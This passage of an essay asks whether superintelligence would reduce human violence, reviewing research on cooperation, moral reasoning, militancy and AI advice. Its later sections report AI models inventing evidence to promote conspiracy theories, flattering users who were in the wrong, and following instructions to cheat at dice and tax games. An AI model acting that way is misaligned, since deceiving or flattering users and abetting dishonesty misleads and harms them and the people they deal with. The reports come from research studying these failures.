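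Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had British university students play this repeated game for money. Each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both cheated. If only one cheated, he got 50 and the other player got 12. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, so the average game lasted four rounds. Two players who always cooperated could expect 192 points each. A player who cheated at once, and whose partner never trusted him again, could expect 50 points in the first round and 25 in each of about three more, for a total of 125, which is 67 fewer than if both had cooperated throughout.

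The students had taken an abstract reasoning test two days earlier. The researchers put the higher scorers in one room and the lower scorers in another, without telling them. Each student then played many games with changing partners. Cooperation began at about the same level in both rooms. Over the session it rose to between 80 and 90 per cent among the higher scorers and stayed at about 40 per cent among the lower scorers.

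Much of the difference arose because lower scorers were more likely to cheat just after both players had cooperated, which gained them two extra points but ruined a profitable arrangement. Proto and colleagues compare this to what psychologists call goal neglect, in which someone knows a rule and can state it but fails to apply it when it matters. This is at least a little like a man throwing a punch even though he knows it will get him fired.

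The higher scorers' advantage in cooperation disappeared when games were likely to be short. With a 50 per cent chance of another round, an average game lasted only two rounds, and in all but one session the higher scorers cooperated about as little as everyone else. The advantage also disappeared when players had nothing to gain by deserting a cooperative partner. In a game called the stag hunt, two players get 48 points each if they hunt a stag together, while a player who hunts a hare gets 25 whatever the other does. Both groups soon learned to hunt the stag together.

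The higher scorers weren't nicer either. When the researchers asked players after the experiment whether they had cooperated because it felt right, the two groups gave similar answers. When a partner cheated, the higher scorers punished him at least as readily as the lower scorers did. These results fit prudence very well, because the higher scorers behaved better than the lower scorers only when doing so benefited them and the other player could retaliate.

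An older experiment suggests that prudence is not the whole explanation. Stephen Burks and colleagues (2009) had trainee truck drivers play a game only once, so they could not gain later by cooperating. One player could send money to another, who could then send some back. Drivers with higher test scores sent more. When it was their turn to repay, they returned more to people who had trusted them and less to people who had not. A purely selfish player would have returned nothing. The higher-scoring drivers seem to have had a stronger sense of fair exchange, though they were not kinder to everyone.

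Cooperation also depends on whom people interact with. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) reports a later experiment with 214 people in Heidelberg, which compared groups separated by intelligence score with mixed groups. Lower scorers learned to cooperate more when they played with higher scorers. The high-scoring groups cooperated about 10 per cent more often than the mixed groups in the first twenty games, but the gap then disappeared. Groups made up only of lower scorers stayed behind. Higher scorers earned less in mixed groups than among themselves, and they became slower to forgive a partner who had cheated.

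Those players did not know how clever their partners were. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players each other's intelligence scores and found that they cooperated less, because higher scorers trusted a partner less once they knew the partner had scored lower. Something similar could happen if some people had much better AI than others and everybody knew it.

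Playing for points in a laboratory is very different from violence. As in Pinker's version of the game, neither player was stronger than the other.

### Reasoning about oneself

Professional ethicists ought to be better than anyone at applying moral reasoning to their own conduct. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) asked 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments about their views and habits. Topics included voting, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, eating meat and keeping in touch with one's mother. Where possible, the researchers also checked what the professors actually did.

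The ethicists had somewhat stricter opinions than the other professors but did not behave noticeably better. The clearest case was meat, where about 60 per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating mammals was morally bad, against 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of the non-philosophers, and the difference was not reliable. The researchers also sent the professors e-mails that appeared to come from students. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, 62 per cent of the ethicists and 58 per cent of the non-philosophers replied. Professors who said they answered at least 98 per cent of students' e-mails answered about 64 per cent of the ones the researchers sent.

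Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019) describes a repeat of the survey with 417 German-speaking professors. The results were much the same, except that this time the ethicists reported eating less meat. Singer and others have spent fifty years arguing about meat in particular, so their arguments may have changed what ethicists eat.

*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) presents its results as a challenge to the idea that moral reasoning has much power over what people do. The challenge is limited because the survey compared ethicists with equally intelligent professors in other fields, and hardly anyone in either group was violent. The survey also cannot show how the ethicists would have behaved in another job. Perhaps people who find it hard to be good are drawn to ethics, and would have behaved worse without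 it.

Intelligence may help people fool themselves. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues made this case in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), using a problem that most people get wrong. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives a version in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. These figures favour gun control, because crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with it and 84 per cent of those without. Someone who compared only 223 with 107 would wrongly conclude that gun control increases crime.

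Kahan and colleagues gave people the same numbers, presented as being about either a skin cream or guns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version. On the gun version, being good with numbers helped people only if the right answer suited their politics. The researchers concluded that numerate people checked the tempting wrong answer when they disliked it and accepted it when they liked it. If that were generally true, giving everyone superintelligence might make political hatred worse.

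People who are better with numbers probably aren't generally more politically biased when they interpret data. Emil Persson and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance and got mixed results in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand count one successful replication by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. They then ran the experiment on 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original, with questions on guns, health care, immigration, policing and tax. People who were better with numbers gave more correct answers whether or not the answer suited their side.

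This supports premise 1, but people were still about nine percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their side. Skill with numbers made people more accurate, but this bias was as large among the numerate as among everyone else.

### The exceptionally gifted

Some people think the link between intelligence and goodness is especially strong among the most intelligent. Alan Thompson, a former consultant to the families of child prodigies, argues in *Solace* (Thompson, 2025) that the cleverest one in ten thousand children tend to be unusually compassionate, and that superintelligence should therefore be kind. He cites Lewis Terman, who began following about 1,500 bright Californian children in the 1920s. Terman reported that at nine they did as well on tests of trustworthiness as ordinary children did at fourteen, and that few of them later committed crimes. Thompson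 also cites Leta Hollingworth and Miraca Gross, who studied much smaller groups of even cleverer children and described them as truthful and concerned about justice.

None of this is strong evidence. Terman found most of his children by asking teachers to name their brightest pupils, and a teacher is more likely to think of a bright child who behaves. Many of the children also came from comfortable homes, and Terman did not compare them with their siblings. In Sweden, comparing siblings roughly halved the link between intelligence and violence.

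Gross relied partly on the Defining Issues Test, which asks people to reason about moral dilemmas. Thompson lists two of her pupils with scores of 48 and 50, against an average of about 44 for university students. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored almost 56 in the same table. A more natural conclusion from this is that the test, like any ethics exam, measures moral judgement and not conduct, though Thompson takes the score as a sign that the model is good.

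Thompson admits one exception, the mathematician Ted Kaczynski, who had an IQ of 167 and became the Unabomber. Thompson blames a traumatic hospital stay when Kaczynski was a baby. That may be right, but a theory is hard to test if every exception can be put down to a bad childhood. One murderer can't refute a claim about averages, but Kaczynski's case suggests, more importantly, that intelligence can make a violent person do more harm. He sent or planted bombs for seventeen years, killing three people and injuring 23, and the FBI found him only after his brother recognised his writing. A less intelligent man would probably have gone to prison much sooner.

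### Who gets caught, and what happens if everyone improves

His case also shows why convictions are an imperfect measure of violence. Less intelligent offenders may be easier to identify and may do worse under questioning and in court. Frisell and colleagues think this probably explains part of the strong link in Sweden.

Less intelligent offenders may be more likely to get caught, but that probably doesn't explain all of the link between low IQ and offending. Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva tested this in New Zealand in 1988 by asking teenagers about their own offences. Those who had broken the law without the police noticing had IQs about as low as those known to the police. But teenage delinquency doesn't take much planning, and the result may not hold for carefully planned violence. Court records also miss most organised violence. Generals who order the shelling of towns are rarely convicted,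 and they probably did well on their aptitude tests. Many terrorists are also well educated.

Even if every violent act were recorded, we could not learn from comparing people what would happen if everyone became more intelligent together. For a rough upper guess, suppose that intelligence explains the whole link between IQ and violent convictions found by comparing brothers, and that every man in Sweden gained 15 IQ points. The share with a violent conviction would then fall from 6.6 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. This reduction of nearly a third would be well worth having, but it would still leave a lot of violence.

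The real effect could be smaller, because some benefits of intelligence depend on having more of it than other people. The Swedish army adjusted its scale every year, so a score of seven meant that a man was cleverer than most others called up that year. Such a man tends to get a better job, and then has more to lose by hitting someone. If everyone's intelligence rose equally, he would have no greater advantage in getting a good job than before.

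The effect of making everyone more intelligent could also be larger than differences between individuals suggest. In the experiments of Proto and colleagues, the two groups of students cooperated equally at first, and their cooperation rates diverged only as they learned what to expect from the people around them. A clever player whose partners keep cheating soon has to cheat as well. Comparing him with his neighbour would then understate what both could gain if they became more intelligent at the same time.

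## Whether more moral people are less violent

Premise 3, that more moral people are less violent, depends on what we mean by "more moral". A person could become more moral by adopting truer moral views, by caring more about the views they already hold, or by doing less harm.

If "more moral" means doing less harm, premise 3 is true by definition. Premise 2 then has to mean that better reasoning makes people do less harm, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

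With either of the other meanings, premise 3 could be false. For example, a father might believe that family honour requires him to kill his daughter, but keep putting it off because he loves her. If he started to care more about doing what he thinks is right, she would be in more danger. Truer moral views would save her if he acted on them. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible if people's moral views become truer and they also care more about acting on them. How much this would reduce violence depends on whether violent people are mostly ignoring their morals or following them.

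### Violence as a duty

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai think violent people are mostly following their own moral beliefs. In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), they call most violence "the exercise of moral rights and obligations", meaning that it seems right to the attacker. Fiske and Rai don't approve of it themselves.

Fiske and Rai think people use violence to enforce the rules of four basic kinds of relationship. People may belong to a group that shares what it has, one person may have authority over another, two people may keep things even between them, or people may deal in proportion, as buyers and sellers do. A father beats a son who defies his authority, and a gang member gets even for an attack on a friend. People who carry out ethnic cleansing believe that outsiders are polluting their group. *Virtuous Violence* counts the bombing of Hiroshima as a case of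 proportion, because it was meant to save American lives as efficiently as possible.

According to Sullivan's *The 'Breaking Bad' Syndrome?* (2014), Fiske and Rai drew on a wide range of research, including thousands of interviews with violent offenders. They found that many men who beat their partners feel entitled or even obliged to do it, and that gang members who fail to retaliate risk being called cowards by their friends. They think the main exceptions are psychopaths, who commit only a small share of all violence.

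This may stretch the word "moral" too far. Knight (2015), in a review also called *Virtuous Violence*, complains that Fiske and Rai group together a vast range of practices. Knight says that on their account, a bank robber who fires his gun is trying to improve his moral standing among his peers, get even with rivals or correct an injustice. Getting even can be a moral motive, but wanting to impress your friends usually isn't. Fiske and Rai also accept, in the chapter *The prevailing wisdom*, that people typically have several motives at once, some for violence and some against it. Most violence could therefore have a moral motive without that motive being the deciding one.

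### Motives and excuses

Offenders may also invent their moral motives. Interviews take place after the crime, when the offender wants to look better than he is. *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* describes a 1953 study of embezzlers who told themselves that they had "only borrowed the money". The criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued in 1957 that young delinquents prepare their justifications before they act. So even a justification that comes before the crime may be only an excuse, as when a boy who already wants to hit someone tells himself that the other boy deserves it.

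If violence usually works like this, premise 3 looks more plausible. Someone who needs an excuse for violence already thinks it is normally wrong, and if he cared more about acting morally, he would find his excuses harder to accept. But if Fiske and Rai are right, caring more about acting morally would make many people more violent.

Rai told Sullivan that he and Fiske are describing what motivates people to act in the first place. His statement doesn't prove that they are right, but some of their cases are hard to explain as excuses. They quote parents of earlier generations who, when they did not beat a child, feared they were neglecting his moral development. These parents felt this fear without having hit the child, so they had no beating to excuse. Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, also dispute the general theory that people decide what to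 do first and find moral reasons later.

Both accounts are probably true, but of different people. The drunk who says a stranger was asking for it is likely making an excuse, while the anxious parent probably isn't.

In an experiment reported in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017), seeing victims as less than human made people more willing to harm them for gain, but no more willing to harm them for moral reasons. Behavioral Scientist's *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them* suggests that this is because a person who wants to punish somebody wants a fellow human being to suffer. If so, the wider concern for others that Singer hopes for would protect a shopkeeper from a robber more than it would protect a supposed traitor from a mob.

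Fiske told Sullivan that if people are violent because they think it is right, all you have to do is convince them that it is wrong. He and Rai say that successful programmes for gang members and abusive partners do this by showing them that other people find their violence unacceptable. This supports premise 3 as a claim about truer moral views. But a gang member who changes his mind still has to live among friends who will despise him for it.

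### Values people won't sell

People who care deeply about a moral view may also be harder to make peace with. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone in the experiments opposed compromise on the issue they were asked about, but some, whom the paper calls moral absolutists, said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify it. Among the settlers, 46 per cent were absolutists about keeping all of the Land of Israel, and more than 80 per cent of the refugees were absolutists about their right to return.

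The researchers then showed each person one of three versions of an imaginary peace deal, chosen at random. In one set for settlers, the basic deal created two states and required Israel to give up 99 per cent of the West Bank. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third had no money, but the Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return.

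Adding money to the deal made settlers who merely disliked the compromise less angry and less supportive of violence, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. Palestinian students reacted the same way to offers of money from Israel. In another experiment with settlers, the deal added a life of peace and prosperity instead of money, and this also backfired among absolutists.

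The deal worked much better if the other side gave up something sacred of its own. A symbolic concession from Israel nearly halved the odds that absolutist refugees would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. The concession did not make them think the deal was more likely to succeed, so they seem to have valued the gesture for itself.

These were opinions about imaginary deals, and few people who approve of violence commit any. Ginges and Atran note that sacred causes usually move only a small part of a population to violent acts. Most people are also more flexible than the absolutists. According to *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians both preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to their current situation. But the absolutists have such strong moral motivation that they find an offer of money insulting, and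 *What Sustains Wars* warns that trying to buy off committed extremists could backfire for this reason.

### Educated militants

In Sweden, men with higher test scores had fewer convictions for ordinary violence. The pattern looks different for people who kill for a cause. In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, Krueger and Malečková (2003) studied 129 fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, who died between 1982 and 1994. About 47 per cent had at least attended secondary school, against 38 per cent of Lebanese people of similar age. About 28 per cent were poor, against 33 per cent of the population, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

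Krueger and Malečková call their findings suggestive rather than definitive. They knew the schooling of only 78 fighters and the economic circumstances of only 50. The fighters had most often died while attacking a military post, which not everyone would call terrorism. But education didn't seem to make people oppose violence either. In a December 2001 poll of 1,357 Palestinians, supporters of armed attacks on Israeli targets outnumbered opponents by 46 percentage points among people who could not read and by 68 points among those who had studied beyond secondary school.

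Terrorists can be well educated even if education doesn't make people want to become terrorists, because organisations can choose whom they accept. *The Quality of Terror* (Bueno De Mesquita, 2005) models a case where people with little education or ability are the most likely to volunteer, since they have less to give up, but the organisation picks the most capable volunteers. A Hamas leader quoted by Krueger and Malečková complained that it was hard to select only a few from the hordes of young men begging for suicide missions.

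Terrorist organisations have good reason to be selective about recruits. According to *Attack Assignments in Terror Organizations and The Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (Benmelech and Berrebi, 2007), 18 per cent of 148 Palestinian suicide bombers had gone beyond high school, against 8 per cent of the Palestinian population. Older and better-educated bombers attacked more important targets, failed less often and killed more people. Bloom's *Constructing expertise* suggests that groups may alternate between recruiting for numbers and recruiting for skill. But if some volunteers are kept out by a lack of ability, an AI that made up for it would make them more useful to recruiters.

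This kind of selection doesn't fully explain why so many violent Islamists studied engineering. Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, collected the names of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. They could find out what 178 of them had studied at university, and 78 of these (44 per cent) had studied engineering, compared with about 18 per cent of male students in their home countries.

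Gambetta and Hertog rejected the explanation that terrorist groups have so many engineers because they need people who can build bombs. They told Good Authority, a political science site, that engineers were no more likely than other graduates to have technical jobs in these groups, and that only 15 per cent of those whose role they could identify made bombs. Car mechanics and former soldiers would be at least as useful. Groups may still want able recruits in general. Gambetta and Hertog mention that al-Qaeda's founding rules gave preference to members with a college degree. But that would not explain why the groups got so many engineers and so few doctors.

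Gambetta and Hertog think engineers are over-represented among Islamist militants because of a combination of frustrated ambition and a liking for order and clear answers. Engineering attracts some of the most ambitious students in the Middle East, who are bitterly disappointed if they can't find good jobs. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers have had good jobs, they are not over-represented among militants. The evidence that engineers like order and clear answers is weaker, because much of it comes from surveys of American academics, and being religious and conservative is very different from joining al-Qaeda. *Engineers of jihad* also finds that engineers are absent from violent left-wing groups, where students of the humanities and social sciences are prominent, so a different education may only change which violent cause people join.

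None of this shows that education makes people dangerous. Gambetta and Hertog found far fewer graduates among Islamist militants in the West than among those elsewhere. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, combined 127 studies from developed democracies and found that social background, including education, generally had only a weak link with radical views and violence. The strongest links were with psychological traits and predictors of ordinary crime, such as low self-control and delinquent friends. Wolfowicz and colleagues also note that fewer than 1 per cent of people with radical views act on them violently. Improving everyone's self-control might therefore prevent some terrorism even if nobody's opinions changed.

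### When violence follows from good reasons

Most of the violent people discussed so far in this section held moral views that outsiders would reject. It is harder to decide what premise 3 implies about people whose reasons for violence seem good.

Suppose a young woman in an occupied country stays out of the resistance because she thinks all killing is wrong. She asks a superintelligence about the ethics of war, and it explains the conditions philosophers have traditionally set, including a just cause, no peaceful alternative, a reasonable chance of success and no deliberate attacks on civilians. She concludes that a war of liberation would meet them all and takes up a rifle. Many of us would say that her views have become truer and that she is brave to act on them, but she has also become violent. Edge's *People Kill Because It's The Right Thing To Do* connects Fiske and Rai's thesis to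 just-war theory, which exists because most people already allow exceptions to the rule against killing.

However, the same conditions rule out most wars, and the occupying soldiers can consult a superintelligence too. Her moral improvement leads to violence only because the soldiers and their government have not become as moral as she has. If they had, the soldiers would go home and she would have no one to fight.

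Suppose a man accepts Singer's view of animal suffering. He thinks of the local slaughterhouse roughly as his neighbours would think of a death camp, and one night he breaks in and wrecks the machinery. In Prindle Institute's *Uncivil Disobedience with Candice Delmas* (2021), the philosopher Candice Delmas says that civil disobedients, as usually defined, act openly, accept arrest and do not smash things. His break-in doesn't fit that definition, and it isn't violence in the sense used here either, because he hurt nobody.

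But the saboteur may use fire next time, which could kill the night watchman. Singer has warned the animal movement against hurting people. The saboteur might agree only because a death would turn the public against his cause. In that case, he would have no reason to avoid endangering the watchman if the public wouldn't react that way.

### Whether careful people would agree

A defender of premise 3 can reply that better reasoning would correct most of the moral beliefs that lead to violence. Pinker accepts that such beliefs cause much of it. In his foreword to *Virtuous Violence*, he writes that most violent people think they are serving a higher moral good, and Knight quotes him as saying that "the world has far too much morality".

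Pinker thinks reason reduces violence partly by removing false beliefs. For example, people who know what causes hail won't burn witches for it. He also thinks reason leads people to stop treating things like blasphemy and homosexuality as moral offences, until their morality is mostly about not hurting or cheating each other. On this view, if the moral Flynn effect is real, it made people better partly by giving them fewer reasons to punish each other. Pinker wants people to keep this smaller morality, so Knight is unfair to read him as saying that the world would improve if everybody forgot morality and became selfish.

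The point about false beliefs is persuasive, and a superintelligence should be very good at correcting them. That would remove some supposed moral offences, but reasoning also leads people to condemn things they once accepted. Slave-owning was once an ordinary business, and Singer's arguments have led many people to see eating meat as a moral question. Each new offence can give somebody a new reason to use force, even when the act really is wrong.

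Pinker's reply therefore assumes that careful reasoners will come to agree, and that they will agree on peaceful views. They have not agreed about when to go to war, though they may well agree about hail. In a 2026 episode on preventive war, the presenter of the podcast Surprising Ethics was unsure that any single view was dominant. Philosophers also disagree about the foundations of ethics. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, they split fairly evenly between judging acts by their consequences, by moral rules and by the character of a virtuous person.

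These may be hard questions with right answers that a superintelligence could find and explain to everyone. But if the answers depend on what people already cared about, as Hume's argument suggests, two people could reason perfectly and still disagree. They would then have one less reason to be patient with each other, because neither could hope that the other would eventually notice a mistake.

Even if everyone would eventually agree, some people would get there before others. John Brown was right about slavery at a time when many white Americans defended or tolerated it. In 1856 he led a party that killed five pro-slavery settlers in Kansas, and three years later he seized a federal armoury, hoping to start a slave revolt. If half a country came to see slaughterhouses as Brown saw plantations while the other half still wanted to eat meat, the two halves would have a new reason to fight.

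## Whether advice from a smarter machine improves conduct

According to Premise 1, people with access to superintelligence will reason better, but whether they do depends on how they use it. For example, a man who is furious with his brother over their mother's will could talk the quarrel through with an AI assistant until he understands why his brother feels cheated, and he might then handle the next family quarrel better by himself. He could also simply follow its advice to wait a week before replying, or have it negotiate with his brother for him.

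A man who consults the machine reasons better afterwards only if he learns something from it. If he just follows its advice, he may behave better without reasoning any better, just as a driver with satellite navigation can find the right street without knowing the city. If he lets the machine handle the quarrel, the result depends mostly on what he asks for and what the machine will do. So people could become less violent even if premise 1 is false, provided that the machine gives good advice and they take it.

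### An adviser for people who fall short

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) note that people often fail to meet their own standards. For example, someone who cares about the environment throws a cup into the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of or where the rubbish goes. They propose software that would take her principles, gather the facts and show her which option fits those principles best. If she couldn't state her principles, the software would infer them from her answers to questions about various situations.

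Giubilini and Savulescu base their artificial adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary being who knows every non-moral fact, can think about all of them at once, and judges consistently, without emotion or self-interest. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, but the adviser would apply each user's own moral principles, such as Catholic or utilitarian ones. Giubilini and Savulescu want it to respect people's autonomy and expect surprising advice to make people think. For example, a utilitarian who is told that she should give half her income to charity might decide to give a third, or she might conclude that such a demanding theory can't be right. Either could be a thoughtful response, but she can also escape any advice she dislikes by changing her principles.

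Giubilini and Savulescu admit that good judgement is not enough to make people act well. They mention patients with brain damage who know how they ought to behave but no longer do so, because they have lost emotions such as sympathy and guilt. They therefore suggest connecting the adviser to sensors. In one study, married couples were more aggressive when their blood sugar was low, so a contact lens that measured glucose might warn someone to put off an argument.

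Unprompted warnings, such as a message about the user's blood sugar, are the part of the proposal most relevant to violence, because many assaults begin as quarrels and hardly anyone stops mid-quarrel to ask for ethical advice. But warnings help only people who want to keep their temper, and someone who is already shouting may not welcome one.

Israetel wants people to rely on AI much more than this. In his debate with Shapira, he said that the real question is now how to make yourself as open as possible to an AI's guidance, rather than what to tell it to do. He imagines smart glasses that show factory workers green arrows and red crosses, so that they know what to pick up and what to leave alone. The glasses would reduce mistakes, but workers might understand the job no better than before. Israetel also expects to ask a superintelligence what it means to be a good person. He thinks people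 will first align it with the best human values, and that it will then start aligning people with better ones.

He also thinks it would understand that war is almost never worthwhile, except in self-defence. Hitler, he says, could have become very powerful by trading with the countries he invaded. He was answering Shapira, who had argued that people evolved to treat each other well because they depend on each other, and that someone who could control everybody else would do better by controlling them. Shapira's argument was about machines, but it also applies to the advice a machine would give. A superintelligence that honestly told rulers what would benefit them would advise most of them against invading their neighbours, but it would also have to tell a ruler if he could conquer his neighbour with few losses.

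MacAskill and Moorhouse are more cautious. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they say AI advice could radically improve on unaided human judgement, even about ethics and politics, and they expect AI to improve people's reasoning overall. But they also think an adviser's character will matter. It could affect whether an AI helps a politician pursue his own narrow interests or refuses, and whether it confirms what he already believes or encourages him to question it. The politician might also ignore good advice. Officials can already consult impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty instead.

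### Learning facts and learning to judge them

Some of the best evidence that people can learn from AI comes from research on conspiracy theories, which occasionally lead to violence. In 2016 a man fired a rifle inside a Washington pizzeria because he believed people there were holding children prisoner. If someone had convinced him otherwise, he would have had no reason to go.

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people explain to GPT-4 why they believed a conspiracy theory, and the AI then argued against their reasons. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that people's confidence in the theories fell by about 20 per cent and that the effect lasted a couple of months.

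*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) concludes that the AI worked mainly by giving people relevant evidence against what they believed. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect disappeared when researchers told the AI to persuade people without such evidence. This is encouraging for premise 1, because people seem to have responded to reasons and not just to an AI that was patient, friendly and nonjudgmental.

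However, someone can learn that one story is false without becoming better at judging the next one. Rani and colleagues tested this with 67 people over a month. Participants looked at news headlines with pictures, some real and some made by AI, and said which were real. They then discussed their answers with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to talk them out of mistakes. Afterwards they judged new items without help.

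People were 21 per cent more accurate with the chatbot's help. But in the unaided tests after these conversations, they were 15.3 per cent less accurate in the fourth week than at the start. Rani and colleagues warn that AI may make people worse at spotting false news in the long run.

The study is better evidence that people failed to learn than that the chatbot harmed them. Participants also judged some items at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot, and their accuracy on these did not change reliably. The group was small and each test used only four new items, but participants had a month of practice with a good adviser, since the researchers had removed the items their system got wrong. The chatbot's job was to persuade them, and an AI that asked questions and made them find the clues themselves might have taught them more.

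### Persuasion in both directions

False evidence can also persuade people. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The difference in size could easily be due to chance. Compared with people the AI had argued out of a theory, those it had argued into one rated its arguments more highly, and their trust in AI rose more.

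Ordinary GPT-4o misled people just as readily and about as effectively. One participant was 49 per cent confident that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99 per cent, and they were writing about the need to stand up to the powerful. A second conversation, correcting the first, lowered their confidence to 10 per cent. Such corrections generally left people believing the theories slightly less than they had at the beginning.

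True arguments did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for one. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for one. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

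An AI that has to stick to the truth is therefore much better at correcting mistakes than at spreading them. But people may not be able to tell whether they have one. In the first experiment, participants thought the AI was about equally unbiased whichever side it argued for. So Premise 1 depends on the honesty of whoever gives the AI its instructions, and greater intelligence could make a dishonest AI more convincing.

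These experiments were also about facts. The man in the pizzeria was right that people should rescue imprisoned children, and his only mistake was believing there were any there. A gang member who wants revenge may know exactly who attacked his friend, so an AI would have no factual mistake to correct.

### Advice that people like to hear

An AI can also mislead someone by taking his side in a quarrel. Researchers call an AI's excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined eleven leading models and found sycophancy in all of them. The models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were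 in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how this affects people. In one, 800 people remembered a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with either a flattering AI or a more candid one. Those who talked to the flattering AI felt about 25 per cent more strongly that they had been right, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined being in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. The flattering reply reduced willingness to make amends by 28 per cent in one and 21 per cent in the other. It made no difference whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a human.

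An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), suggests a reason. The flattering AI mentioned the other person less often and said less about that person's point of view. Singer hopes reasoning will have almost the opposite effect.

These results are more relevant to violence than the conspiracy experiments, because many assaults begin as personal quarrels. But the quarrels were fairly minor, and people reported only what they were willing to do. The live experiment also compared a flattering AI with a candid one and had no group without AI, so its result could mean that the flattering AI made people less willing to apologise, that the candid one made them more willing, or both.

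People preferred the flattering kind of machine, which may make it hard to give everyone the candid kind. They thought the flattering machine's replies were better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that users will prefer honest and reliable models, so that competition between companies will favour honesty. That may be true when people can check the answers, such as whether a piece of software works, but it looks doubtful for questions about who was to blame for a divorce. A company that trained a superintelligence to please its users might make it very good at flattering them.

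### Handing over the task

People may also behave worse when a machine acts for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with dice in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten rolls in private and got one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest.

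Others had to let a machine report for them. When people wrote an exact rule for each possible roll, about 75 per cent told the machine to report honestly. When they trained it by choosing among sets of examples, about half chose the honest set. When people simply set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose complete accuracy.

Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the cheating. Someone who turns a machine's dial towards profit can tell himself that he never asked it to lie. Powerful people have long given orders this way. In 1170 Henry II of England supposedly complained that nobody would rid him of Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, and four of his knights killed Becket. A superintelligence that worked out the details of vague requests could give everyone the same excuse, unless it asked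 what they meant.

In further experiments, AI models followed instructions to cheat more often than people did. Participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or an AI. They asked for about as much cheating from one as from the other in the dice game, and for only slightly more from the AI in a game about paying tax. People followed only 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The four AI models followed about 95 per cent of these requests in the dice game and about 60 per cent in the tax game.

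All four models are now old, and later ones may refuse more often. A general reminder that dishonesty is unfair made the four somewhat more likely to refuse, but a flat ban on misreporting dice rolls, added to the end of the user's own instructions, worked best. Writing such a ban in advance for every way of hurting somebody would be much harder than writing one for dice.

Cheating for a few cents is very different from violence, and delegation can also make people behave better. In 2019 the computer scientist Celso de Melo and colleagues reported that people cooperated more when they programmed a self-driving car in advance than when they made each choice themselves. People are less likely to be angry or tempted when they give instructions ahead of time. The man with the grudge against his brother might benefit from letting an assistant handle the correspondence, as long as he instructs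 it on a calm day and asks for a fair settlement instead of the largest possible share.

### Chatbots and real attacks

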